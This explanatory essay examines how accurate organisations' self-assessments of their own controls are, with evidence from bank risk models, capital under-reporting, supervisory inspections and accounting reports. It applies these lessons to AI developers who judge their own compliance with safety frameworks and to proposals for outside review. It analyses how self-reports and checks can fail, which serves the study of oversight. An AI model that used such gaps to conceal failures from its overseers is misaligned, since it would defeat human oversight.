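# How Reliable Are Self-Assessed Controls? Evidence from Banking, Accounting and Pollution, and Lessons for AI Safety Frameworks

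## What a self-assessed control is and how its accuracy can be tested

Many rules leave an organisation to judge whether its own safeguards work. Banks rate their own defences against fraud and error, managers of US listed companies declare every year whether their accounting checks are effective, factories report their own pollution, and developers of advanced AI systems decide whether they have kept to safety rules they wrote themselves. There is a good argument for this, since staff know far more about a safeguard than an outside inspector can learn in a short visit. But the same staff are often worse off if they report that a safeguard is failing. In banking, accounting and pollution control, researchers and regulators have compared some of these self-assessments with other records, so there is evidence on how far to trust them.

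### Rating a control

A control is a procedure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. For example, a company might pay a supplier's invoice only after a clerk has matched it to a delivery receipt. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), published by the Center for Audit Quality, a US body that represents company auditors, includes this example. The matching rule is a preventive control because it stops a bad payment before it happens. Regularly comparing the company's cash records with the bank's is a detective control because it finds bad payments after the money has gone.

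Many controls split a job between people. For example, an employee who can request a payment cannot also sign the cheque. Two people are less likely to collude than one is to cheat, and less likely to make the same mistake. But people sometimes collude and managers sometimes override the rule, so the Center for Audit Quality says that even a well-designed system provides only "reasonable" assurance.

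In a self-assessment, an organisation or a unit within it judges whether its own controls work or whether it has met its own commitments. Banks have a settled routine for this, which The Global Treasurer's *The methodology behind risk and control self assessment* (2008) sets out step by step. Suppose the paper-buying company's accounts department follows these steps.

1. The staff list what could go wrong, drawing on audit reports, past losses and regulators' reviews. They might pay for goods that never arrived, pay one invoice twice, or pay a supplier that does not exist. They rate each risk high, medium or low as if there were no controls at all (the "inherent" risk).
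2. Against each risk they list the controls that are supposed to deal with it.
3. They rate each control. Is it well designed, and does it work in practice? The clerk may match every invoice, or may wave a few through on a busy Friday.
4. They state the risk left over once the controls have done their work (the "residual" risk).

For the first step, a textbook chapter, *Risk and Control Self‐Assessments*, acknowledges that line managers can find the idea of inherent risk quite unrealistic, and it is hard to picture an accounts department with no checks of any kind. The third step matters most for accuracy. If the staff rate the invoice check as effective when it is not, they will also understate the residual risk, and senior managers may leave the problem alone because the form shows it as solved.

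The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends in *Operational risk* (2026) that banks record enough detail for an independent reviewer to work out how they reached their ratings. US bank regulators similarly advise, in a handbook page called *Control Self-Assessments*, that the form should name the people who completed and reviewed it and that internal auditors should check it for quality and accuracy.

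### Who checks, and what they can see

Bankers and auditors group the people who check controls inside an organisation into "three lines of defence". The first line is the unit that runs the control. Its staff see the most, including any steps that people skip at the end of the month, but they are assessing their own work.

A risk or compliance team forms the second line. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, it should reach its own view of the unit's risks and controls and keep evidence that it challenged the unit. The team reads forms and loss records from many units, so it can notice one whose ratings look too good. But much of this material comes from the units themselves, and the team's challenge can be weak. When large banks described their practice for the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), some reported that the risk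 team's only part in vetting new products was a seat on the approval committee. The Basel Committee doubted that this gave the team a proper chance to object.

Internal audit, the third line, is a team inside the organisation that checks controls it does not operate and reports to the board. It can check whether the clerk really matched the invoices, but only for a sample, and only in the areas it has chosen for that year. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised its account of the three lines in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that reporting to the board lets auditors raise a problem without undue influence from the managers responsible for it.

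An outside auditor may provide an attestation, which is a signed opinion on the controls that management has assessed. For US listed companies, the auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. The auditor must test controls, and should vary the tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. If the company restricts the work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. These rules give the auditor real power, but the opinion covers the controls on a single date, the auditor may rely in part on the work of the company's own staff, and a committee of the company's board hires the auditor. Many smaller companies are exempt from attestation and publish only management's assessment.

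A regulator can compare many firms and order them to fix problems, but it examines each firm only occasionally. The Basel Committee also allows bank supervisors to use external auditors for their evaluations, so even a regulator may rely on someone else's assessment. Checkers who are further removed from a control generally have less stake in the result but also know less about the control.

AI developers have begun to write down their own controls in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for (such as help with making a biological weapon) and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with a published framework, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The developer normally judges its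 own compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders, and even a company's own board, often cannot tell whether the company is following its framework. It proposes that an independent party check whether a company did what its framework says, not what its models can do. A company with a weak framework could still pass such a review. In late September 2026 the leaders of several large AI firms signed a voluntary accord that promises internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the reports of both internal and external auditors. President Trump, who also signed it, spoke of "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

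### Where the truth comes from

A clean report can mean either that the controls work or that they do not and nobody has noticed or admitted it. More reports of the same kind will not show which is true. In the years after the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies report on their accounting controls, the number of admitted weaknesses fell. According to one researcher in an American Accounting Association announcement, regulators were unsure whether controls had improved or companies had just stopped admitting weaknesses. Answering such a question requires a record that the reporting organisation did not produce, or produced later and against its own interest. Most of the evidence in this field comes from four such records, each biased in a different way.

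Accounting researchers usually test self-assessments against later corrections of the accounts. When a company restates its past accounts to fix a material error, the PCAOB treats the restatement as an indicator of a material weakness, a control flaw serious enough that a material misstatement could reasonably be expected to go undetected. Researchers can then check what the company reported about its controls at the time. But a weakness doesn't always lead to an error, so many companies may have had a broken control and, by luck, accurate accounts. Others had errors that nobody found. Restatements therefore undercount weaknesses at companies that reported effective controls. They may also make companies look worse at spotting weaknesses than they are, because a company that finds and repairs a flaw early may never have to restate, which keeps it out of the sample.

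Repeat measurement suits things that an instrument can read, such as the smoke from a chimney. A second party measures again and compares the result with the first party's report. An unannounced repeat, called a back-check, is better because an organisation that knows the date can reduce its emissions beforehand. The main difficulty is that emissions change from day to day, so a reading reported honestly on Monday can look false when checked on Thursday. The choice of sites can also distort the comparison. If the second party revisits only plants with very low first readings, the new readings will tend to be higher even if nobody lied, because some of the first readings were low by chance. Choosing sites at random removes that problem.

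Inspection can check things that instruments can't measure, such as whether a risk team challenges anyone. The 2014 Basel Committee review suggests what self-scores can miss without inspection. Sixty large banks in 20 jurisdictions answered 180 questions about their own practice on a scale from 1 (not implemented) to 4 (fully complied with), and nobody visited to check. Most gave themselves full marks on the three lines of defence, but their written comments described a wide range of practice that the scores alone would have hidden. A few banks, for example, had given the second line jobs that belonged to the business units. However, inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so the failure rate among the places they visit is usually higher than the overall rate. They can also miss whatever the organisation does not show them.

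The remaining test is to compare self-assessments with outcomes, such as loan defaults, fraud losses and accidents. The Basel Committee suggests that banks check their self-assessments against their actual losses. Outcomes are hard to dispute, but they also depend a lot on luck. A recession can make careful lenders look careless, and a quiet year makes every lender look better. Outcomes are almost useless for testing controls against rare disasters, which are the main concern of AI safety frameworks. If a faulty control lets through one disaster every fifty years on average, the organisation still has about a 90% chance of going five years without one.

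### Two error rates

If a trustworthy record exists, two measures can show how accurate self-assessments are, and their results can be very different. The detection rate is the share of organisations with a weakness that report it. The false-assurance rate is the share of reports of effective controls that are wrong.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 100 have a material weakness, and 32.4 percent of those 100 report it. No sound firm reports a weakness by mistake. The 32.4 percent figure comes from *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011), which studied firms that later restated their accounts.

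| | Reports a weakness | Reports effective controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a weakness | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Has no weakness | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 32 | 968 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is only 32 percent, yet the false-assurance rate is also low, at about 7 percent (68 of the 968 clean reports are wrong). The false-assurance rate is low mainly because most firms had no weakness to report. Even if all 100 weak firms had reported no weakness, it would have been only 10 percent. An investor who reads a clean report in this example therefore learns little, since the chance that the firm has a weakness drops only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

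In general, if a share p of firms has a weakness and the detection rate is d, the false-assurance rate is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), again assuming no false alarms. If p rises to 30 percent and d stays the same, more than a fifth of the clean reports are wrong, even though the firms are as candid as before.

The 10 percent is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measured figure because the reports may understate the true share of weak firms. *SOX 404* (2022), a note for securities lawyers, cites a count by the data firm Audit Analytics in which 5.8 percent of audited control reports for fiscal 2021 disclosed ineffective controls. If the companies filing those reports also caught only 32.4 percent of their weaknesses, about 18 percent of them would have had one, and about 13 percent of the clean reports would have been wrong. This calculation is only an illustration, and Rice and Weber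 caution that their result may not carry over to firms whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

The sample also determines which rate a study can measure. Researchers who start from known failures and look back at the earlier reports can measure a detection rate. To measure a false-assurance rate, they have to start from clean reports and follow them forward, so one rate cannot be used in place of the other.

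### Why a report comes out wrong

Sometimes nobody has checked whether a control works. In the 2014 Basel Committee review, only about two thirds of the banks reported that they had fully implemented risk and control assessments for new products and initiatives. Someone can also complete an assessment form without testing the control. Auditors, too, can leave flaws unexamined, because the PCAOB does not require them to search for flaws less severe than a material weakness, even though several smaller flaws affecting the same account can add up to one.

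In other cases the staff found the flaw but misjudged how serious it was. US accounting rules require them to decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error will get through, and how large it could be. They need not express the probability as a percentage, and they may rate the flaw as less serious if another control would catch the error. Two honest people could easily disagree. The rating matters because a single material weakness makes a company's controls "not effective" as a whole, while a company whose worst flaw is one grade lower can still report that its controls are effective.

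Some organisations know their controls have weaknesses but don't disclose them, and they can have a motive to keep quiet. The American Accounting Association announcement describes a study of 659 firms that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. In that study, only the firms that had admitted weaknesses suffered penalties.

A clean report can be wrong because nobody looked for problems, because people misjudged what they found, or because they concealed it. In practice these causes overlap, since a manager who would rather not know about a problem can test less. Outsiders can't tell the causes apart from the report alone, but the remedies differ. More testing helps when nobody looked, and a clearer threshold or a second opinion helps when people misjudge. These remedies do little about concealment, where it matters more who chooses and pays the checker and whether the checker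 can visit unannounced.

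## Banks that measured their own risk

Large banks routinely rate their own operational controls, but outsiders know little about how accurate the ratings are. The evidence is much better for another kind of self-assessment, in which a bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default or how much it could lose in a day's trading. Regulators use these estimates to decide how much capital the bank must hold, and researchers can soon check them against actual defaults and trading losses.

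### Ratings of operational controls

Operational risk includes fraud, cyber attacks and employees' mistakes. Most banks take two to three months to complete a risk and control self-assessment, according to an industry survey summarised in ProSight's *How Banks Are Refining RCSA Programs*. In the survey, 61 percent of respondents combine offline work with workshops, in which staff discuss the risks and controls in their own area with a facilitator. The Global Treasurer lists greater awareness of controls and more motivation to improve them among the benefits, and a bank could get both even if the ratings were wrong.

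Few studies appear to have tested the ratings directly, and no published study seems to have compared a large set of them with independent tests of the same controls. One obstacle is that banks keep the forms private, and the Basel Committee noted in its 2014 review that their public reports leave out sensitive information about control gaps. Banks also assessed themselves for that review, and they gave some of their lowest marks to their methods for identifying operational risk, which include self-assessments of controls. Some said they used these methods mainly to calculate capital.

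The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took a harsher view, privately rating 11 of the 22 large banks it supervises "insufficient" or "weak" on operational risk, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024). The July 2024 report relied on unnamed people familiar with the ratings. Both the regulator's ratings and the banks' self-assessments are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11 had rated their own controls as sound, which they would need to know to calculate a detection rate.

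For one set of rules, we can compare banks' expectations with supervisors' later findings. In 2013, after the financial crisis had shown that many large banks had inadequate systems for combining data about their risks, the Basel Committee published principles for doing so, with a deadline of 2016. In a 2014 survey reported by A-Team Insight, 14 of 31 banks said they would miss the deadline, and the other 17 did not. *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* reports that supervisors found only three large banks fully compliant at the end of 2017. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that two of 31 were fully compliant in 2022, up from none in its previous report. Although the list of banks changed slightly over these years and supervisors in some countries began to examine banks more closely, the banks had been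 far too optimistic.

### How a low estimate saves capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks often prefer to hold less of it than regulators want, because the same profit spread over less capital gives shareholders a higher return.

Under the first Basel agreement (1988), a bank generally needed €80,000 of capital for an unsecured €1 million loan to a company, however safe the company was. The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank measure risk with its own models if its supervisor approved them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for German corporate loans that show how the calculation works for the same €1 million.

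1. The bank's model estimates the probability that the company will default within a year. The median estimate was 0.38 percent.
2. A formula set by regulators converts this probability into a "risk weight", here 65 percent.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight, so the €1 million loan counts as €650,000 of risk-weighted assets.
4. The bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of that amount, or about €52,000.

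If the estimated probability had been 0.54 percent, the risk weight would have been 76 percent and the bank would have needed about €61,000 of capital. Choosing the lower estimate frees €9,000 for other lending. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low.

Supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and to check the model against actual defaults every year. Loan officers could overrule a model's estimate, but if they did so too often, the supervisor could ask the bank to revise the model.

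### Estimated and actual defaults in Germany

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its default estimates and others still under the standard rules, where the estimates did not affect capital. The bank reported estimates for both, which allowed the two groups to be compared. Behn and colleagues studied 45 such banks from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

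| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were about a third too low where they affected capital and somewhat too high where they did not. The estimates that affected capital were too low in every year of the period, which included a recovery, so an unexpected recession alone would not explain the error.

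The two groups of loans might still have differed in other ways, so the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, one whose capital depended on the estimate and one whose capital did not. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank whose capital depended on it.

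The errors were largest where a low estimate reduced required capital the most. In the safest quarter of the loans under the new rules, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted. Banks with less capital also understated defaults more, while the best-capitalised group overstated them slightly. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

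It is less clear how the banks arrived at the low figures. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly, and a sudden drop would probably have alerted supervisors. Estimates for new loans were worse. By 2010, actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management.

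The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans with low risk estimates. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk, though they do not accuse them of fraud. Honest errors could also fill the register with low estimates, because when several banks assess a company, one whose model is too optimistic can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. But a bank that believed its own low estimate should have charged a low rate. The interest-rate evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because the register doesn't record rates and the researchers had to infer them for a small part of the sample.

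Supervisors had approved all these models and still missed the pattern. They examined one model at a time, so they had fewer loans to look at, and they could not see the interest rates. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still set every probability too low, so a supervisor who checks only the ranking will miss the error.

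### Different banks, same borrower

US regulators collect data that allow a similar comparison without waiting for borrowers to default. When several banks share a large loan, each reports its own estimate of the borrower's default probability. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used 15 banks' estimates from between 2010 and 2013 and measured how far each was from the median estimate for the same loan.

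On average, one bank's estimates were 25 percent below the median and another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probability tended to be 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical estimate of about 0.7 percent. Low estimates make a bank's capital ratio look better, and that effect alone would have produced the opposite pattern.

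Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, in case banks with little capital are just more relaxed about risk. A bank's estimates were still lower, relative to other banks', when its capital ratio was lower. The link was stronger for large loans and weaker for loans to publicly traded companies, about which more information is available. Similarly, Behn and colleagues found less understatement for the few German borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency. In both countries, estimates seem to have been more accurate when a supervisor had something to compare them with.

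This study did not compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, so it cannot show which bank was right. A bank below the median might have been the only accurate one. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks gave very different default probabilities for shared loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement between banks may therefore come from honest differences in their data and methods rather than bias.

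### Trading losses and the back-test

Banks estimate a loss limit for their trading, called value at risk. A bank with a 99 percent one-day limit of $10 million expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Each day it does so is a breach. During the period researchers have studied, banks had to hold capital of at least three times their ten-day limit. They usually calculate that limit by multiplying the one-day limit by the square root of ten, so a bank with a one-day limit of $10 million needed a minimum of about $95 million in capital.

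Regulators back-test a model by counting its breaches. An accurate model should average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, or roughly a year. A bank with up to four breaches was in the "green" zone, and its multiplier stayed at 3. With five to nine, it was in the "yellow" zone, and the multiplier rose with the count. With ten or more, it was in the "red" zone and the multiplier was 4, so the bank in the example needed about $126 million in capital.

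Even an accurate model will sometimes have five breaches by bad luck. If each day has an independent 1 percent chance of a breach, the probability of five or more is

1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k), with k running from 0 to 4,

which comes to about 10.8 percent. The back-test would therefore flag an accurate model about one year in nine. If a bank sets its limit so low that breaches are twice as likely as they should be, it still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone for the year. A bank with four times the proper rate has only a 3 percent chance. In practice breaches cluster in turbulent markets, which makes a single year's count even less reliable.

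The penalty was also mild. Suppose a bank reports only three quarters of its true loss limit. If its daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, it will have about ten breaches a year, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 4. Four times three quarters is three, so the bank then holds the same capital as an honest bank. Its only added burden is closer scrutiny, and until then it has had the use of the capital it saved. Plosser and Santos point to economic models of self-reporting in which the expected punishment must exceed the cost of honesty. The increase in the multiplier alone would not meet that condition, since some banks that under-report will escape it by luck.

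*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined whether banks took advantage of this. It used the published loss limits and breaches of 16 large US, Canadian and European banks, with 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. Breaches are a good measure of under-reporting because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher limit, and so should not have more breaches.

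The banks' limits were too cautious in the calm markets of 2002 to 2006, with only 0.09 breaches a quarter against an expected 0.63. They were too low in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, when regulators needed them most, with 1.52 breaches a quarter. Over the whole period these errors largely offset each other, so the average of 0.54 looks accurate.

Market turmoil accounts for part of the increase, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital as a share of its assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, about twice the average number. The link was stronger when the bank's share price had done badly, which makes new capital harder to raise. Banks with little capital also adjusted their limits less in response to market volatility, so they may have been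 choosing convenient assumptions about volatility.

Badly run banks may have entered the crisis with poor models and lost capital at the same time. To test for this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank that has crossed the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. The researchers argue that a model's quality is unlikely to change so sharply between four breaches and five. That is reasonable, but a sample of 16 banks can't include many cases close to the line, and a model that has just failed five times may simply be bad.

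### The case for internal models and the output floor

The old flat charge rewarded risky lending, because a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one but could earn more interest on the shaky one. Internal models were meant to correct this by using what banks know about their borrowers. The German results partly support the idea, since the approved models did distinguish safer borrowers from riskier ones, and banks expanded their lending most to companies they rated as safe. Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good. They also doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

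Regulators still let banks use internal models for many loans but have limited what banks can gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on higher minimum values for default estimates and on an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard rules would give. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and a lower estimate from its models would not reduce that figure.

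A bank still gains from a low estimate as long as it stays above the floor. In the German data, loans whose capital depended on the estimates had an average risk weight of 49 percent, compared with about 62 percent for loans under the standard rules. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the models' risk weights were about 80 percent of those under the standard rules. A 72.5 percent floor would not have affected a bank with that average, even though the estimates were a third too low.

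Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. In the European Union it began at 50 percent in January 2025, stands at 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. The UK plans to start in January 2027. Large US banks have had a stricter limit since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which does not let their capital requirement fall below the standard one. Until the end of 2032, the EU also lets banks calculate the floor with a risk weight of 65 percent instead of 100 percent for loans to companies without an outside credit rating. This concession applies only if the bank itself estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5 percent or less, the range in which German banks' estimates were least accurate.

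## What on-site bank inspections found

A default estimate that is too low can go unnoticed until enough borrowers have stopped paying. An inspector can often find the problem sooner by reading the loan files. Inspectors have a good record of finding problems, but they have been less consistent at making banks admit losses or change how they lend.

### How an examination works

Banks send their supervisor regular accounts, which its staff can check from their desks. An on-site inspection tests whether those accounts are accurate. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks. About five inspectors arrive without warning, and an inspection takes 66 days on average. They can read a borrower's loan application, the papers behind the bank's approval, the details of any collateral (assets pledged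 against the loan) and the emails between the bank and the borrower. A company may look up to date on its payments only because the bank keeps lending it the money to make them, and the emails may show that the loan officer knows this.

The inspectors can force the bank to reclassify a loan as non-performing and can suggest that it write off part of the loan's value. If they find violations, the Bank of Italy can impose fines, and it refers suspected crimes to prosecutors.

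In the United States, examiners visit larger banks every 12 months and smaller ones every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) explains that these visits end with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on six areas that include capital, loan quality and management. A poor rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and count against it when it wants to merge. Examiners who want changes can start informally by asking the bank's board for a written commitment. Regulators can also issue a cease-and-desist order, remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance.

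At each of the largest US banks, regulators keep a team of resident examiners who work only on that bank all year. Resident examiners can follow a problem from month to month and don't have to relearn the business at each visit. Visiting examiners have less time, but they also have fewer ties to the staff and can arrive unannounced. Anthropic, an AI developer, has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to resident examiners.

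### Bad loans in Italy and Portugal

When a bank admits that a loan has gone bad, it must set money aside for the loss, which reduces its capital. It can put this off by lending more to a company that will probably never repay, a practice known as zombie lending.

To measure how much Italian banks were hiding, Passalacqua and colleagues compared mutual banks that were inspected with ones that were not, over the years 2010 to 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy first excludes the healthier mutual banks, which leaves about 143. It inspects about 77 of these, and a confidential computer ranking and the number of inspectors available in each region largely determine which ones. The researchers used the other 66 or so to estimate what would have happened without an inspection.

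The selection was not truly random, and the researchers did not have the ranking formula. But the two groups differed significantly only in profitability, and their bad loans had followed similar paths before the visits. The researchers also got similar results when they compared banks that inspectors visited early in a given year with banks they visited later.

After an inspection, a bank's stock of bad loans rose by about 3.6 percent relative to uninspected banks. A typical bank with €38 million of bad loans would therefore have reported a little over €1 million more. Most of the change came in the first quarter after the inspection began, so the inspection is the likely cause. Passalacqua and colleagues also give a figure of 12 percent, which they get by adding up the increase over four quarters. Since bad loans are a stock, this seems to count the same loans four times.

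The inspections also reduced the banks' total lending by a little over 2 percent, and it took seven quarters to recover. The banks cut lending only to companies whose loans they had reclassified around the time of the inspection, and they lent more to healthier companies. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff for their control units.

Portugal inspected its eight largest banking groups during its financial rescue. The first inspection of company loans, in 2012, covered construction, real estate and closely related businesses, and the second, in 2013, covered all sectors. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues report in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* that 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors spent 153,000 hours on the two inspections. The inspectors went through loan files one by one and could question the borrowers themselves.

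The banks had to recognise a further €861 million of losses after the first inspection and €1.1 billion after the second, in each case a little over 2 percent of the loans assessed. Bonfim and colleagues estimate that the inspectors' time cost up to about €10 million, or roughly one euro for every €200 of losses uncovered. This estimate excludes the time the banks' own staff spent answering questions.

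The banks became about four percentage points less likely to extend new credit to companies whose debts exceeded their assets, a drop of a fifth from the usual rate, although nobody had ordered them to stop lending to particular companies. After the 2012 inspection, this happened only in the sectors that the inspectors had examined, so the banks had not become more careful in general. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that the banks stopped propping up these companies because they had recognised the losses and no longer had any to hide. If so, supervisors can't expect an inspection of one part of a bank to improve the rest.

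It is less clear whether the inspectors needed to be independent. According to the 2020 version of the study by Bonfim and colleagues, independent auditors carried out the first inspection. Each bank's usual external auditor carried out the second, under guidelines from the central bank and an independent auditor. The two inspections found losses at almost the same rate. But they covered different loans at different times, so the usual auditors might still have missed more losses than independent auditors would have.

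Later defaults can't fully show whether the inspectors judged the loans correctly. In Portugal, the weak companies became one to two percentage points more likely to default within a year of their bank's inspection. Some would have failed anyway, but others may have failed because the inspection led the bank to stop lending to them.

### The European Central Bank's review of 130 banks

In 2014, before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed what their assets were worth. According to the ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014), the review involved more than 6,000 experts at its height and covered the files of about 119,000 borrowers and the value of about 170,000 items of collateral. Neither a bank's usual auditor nor its day-to-day supervisor took part in its review.

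| | Non-performing loans and other exposures |
|---|---|
| As the banks defined them | €743.1 billion |
| Added by using one definition for all banks | €54.6 billion |
| Added by reading files and extending the results to similar loans | €81.3 billion |
| After the review | €879.1 billion |

Total non-performing exposures rose by €135.9 billion, or 18 percent, but about two fifths of the increase came from applying a common definition to all the banks. A bank that had followed a looser national definition had not necessarily hidden anything. The other €81.3 billion is better evidence that banks had misjudged their loans. When reviewers checked borrowers whom banks had classed as sound, they found that 12 percent were non-performing. The reviewers had chosen riskier loans to check, so the rate among all borrowers classed as sound was probably lower.

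The ECB also reduced the stated value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion. Many of these adjustments did not mean that a bank had broken accounting rules, because the ECB often chose a more cautious method where the rules permitted several. The reviewers also recorded no gain when a bank had set aside too much money for losses on a group of loans. The €47.5 billion therefore measures how far the banks fell short of a cautious standard, and is not a neutral estimate of their errors.

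Some of the errors arose because banks had not recently checked what their collateral was worth. For about 105,000 of the 170,000 items, they had no recent valuation that met the ECB's requirements. Across all the items, values came out about 10 percent lower, and roughly half of that drop came from updating old valuations in line with market prices.

The corrected figures mattered most when the ECB tested how the banks would cope with a recession. With the banks' own asset values, the total capital shortfall was €11.2 billion. With the corrected values and what the reviewers had learned about the loans, it was €24.6 billion, spread over 25 banks. Each had two weeks to submit a plan and six to nine months to fill the gap. The 130 banks had already raised €57.1 billion of capital between the start of January and the end of September 2014, which left 13 banks still €9.5 billion short in total.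 The approaching review probably prompted some of this, but the ECB's figures don't show how much.

Desk-based reviews can reach more banks than on-site inspections, but their effect may not last. Demartis (2026) studied supervision of large euro area banks' commercial property loans between 2020 and 2024. After on-site inspections, banks set aside more money against these loans and kept it there. After desk-based reviews, the increase soon faded. Remote checks can still change behaviour if supervisors follow them up. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) studied Brazil, where the central bank uses software to look for problems. It found that the resulting supervisory actions led banks to reveal inconsistencies in their reported credit risk and lend less to weaker companies.

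### Two examiners, one bank

A bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, not only on the bank's condition. Agarwal and colleagues could test this because state and federal examiners take turns at many US banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so federal examiners do not systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. State examiners were more likely to upgrade, which partly reversed the downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement.

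Banks' own figures also changed with the examiner, showing more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners. Some of these changes began shortly before a federal examination was due, which suggests that banks prepared for the stricter examiner.

The state supervisors' professional association objected to an earlier draft of the study in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). It argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate and that state examiners understand local conditions better. It also pointed out that state and federal examiners share information and often discuss ratings, so their examinations are not really independent.

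Agarwal and colleagues partly answer the first objection. Banks failed at higher rates in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, and a wide gap between state and federal examiners at a particular bank also predicted trouble there. This suggests that the stricter examiners were often right. But state examiners also became more lenient when the local economy was weak, and a weak economy itself causes bank failures, so leniency may explain only part of the pattern.

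CSBS wrote that official reviews of failed banks showed examiners had done "a reasonably good job" of identifying the risks. More importantly, it conceded that bank managers did not always respond and that regulators did not always press them hard enough.

### Examiners who stay

An examiner who spends years at one bank may come to see its problems as its managers do. Economists call this capture, a term that also covers cruder cases, such as an examiner who goes easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. The Bank of Italy tries to prevent capture when it chooses an inspection team. Usually, three of the five inspectors come from Rome. The other two come from the local office because staff there know the borrowers, but a local inspector may not lead the team.

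Citigroup is a striking example of how supervisors can misjudge a bank even when they work closely with it. In November 2008 its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was close to shutting its national banks because they were running out of cash. Yet the regulator still rated the group's access to cash a 3, in the middle of the scale. CSBS quotes the federal deposit insurer's official minutes of a meeting at which the insurer's head asked why. The Comptroller replied that the rating anticipated the effect of a government rescue, which the meeting had not yet approved. CSBS adds that regulators never classed any of the largest rescued banks as a "problem" bank. CSBS was defending its own members at the time, but the exchange itself is on the insurer's official record.

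The Comptroller's answer suggests that the regulator knew about the danger and chose a milder rating anyway. The reason could be regulatory capture, or fear that news of a worse rating might hasten the collapse.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar motive among state examiners. High local unemployment explained more of the examiners' leniency than any other factor the researchers tested, and shortages of money and trained staff also contributed. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. This counts against the crudest form of capture, but we can infer little from it about resident examiners, because the state examiners in the study were visitors. A proper test would compare resident and visiting examiners at the same bank, and nobody seems to have published one.

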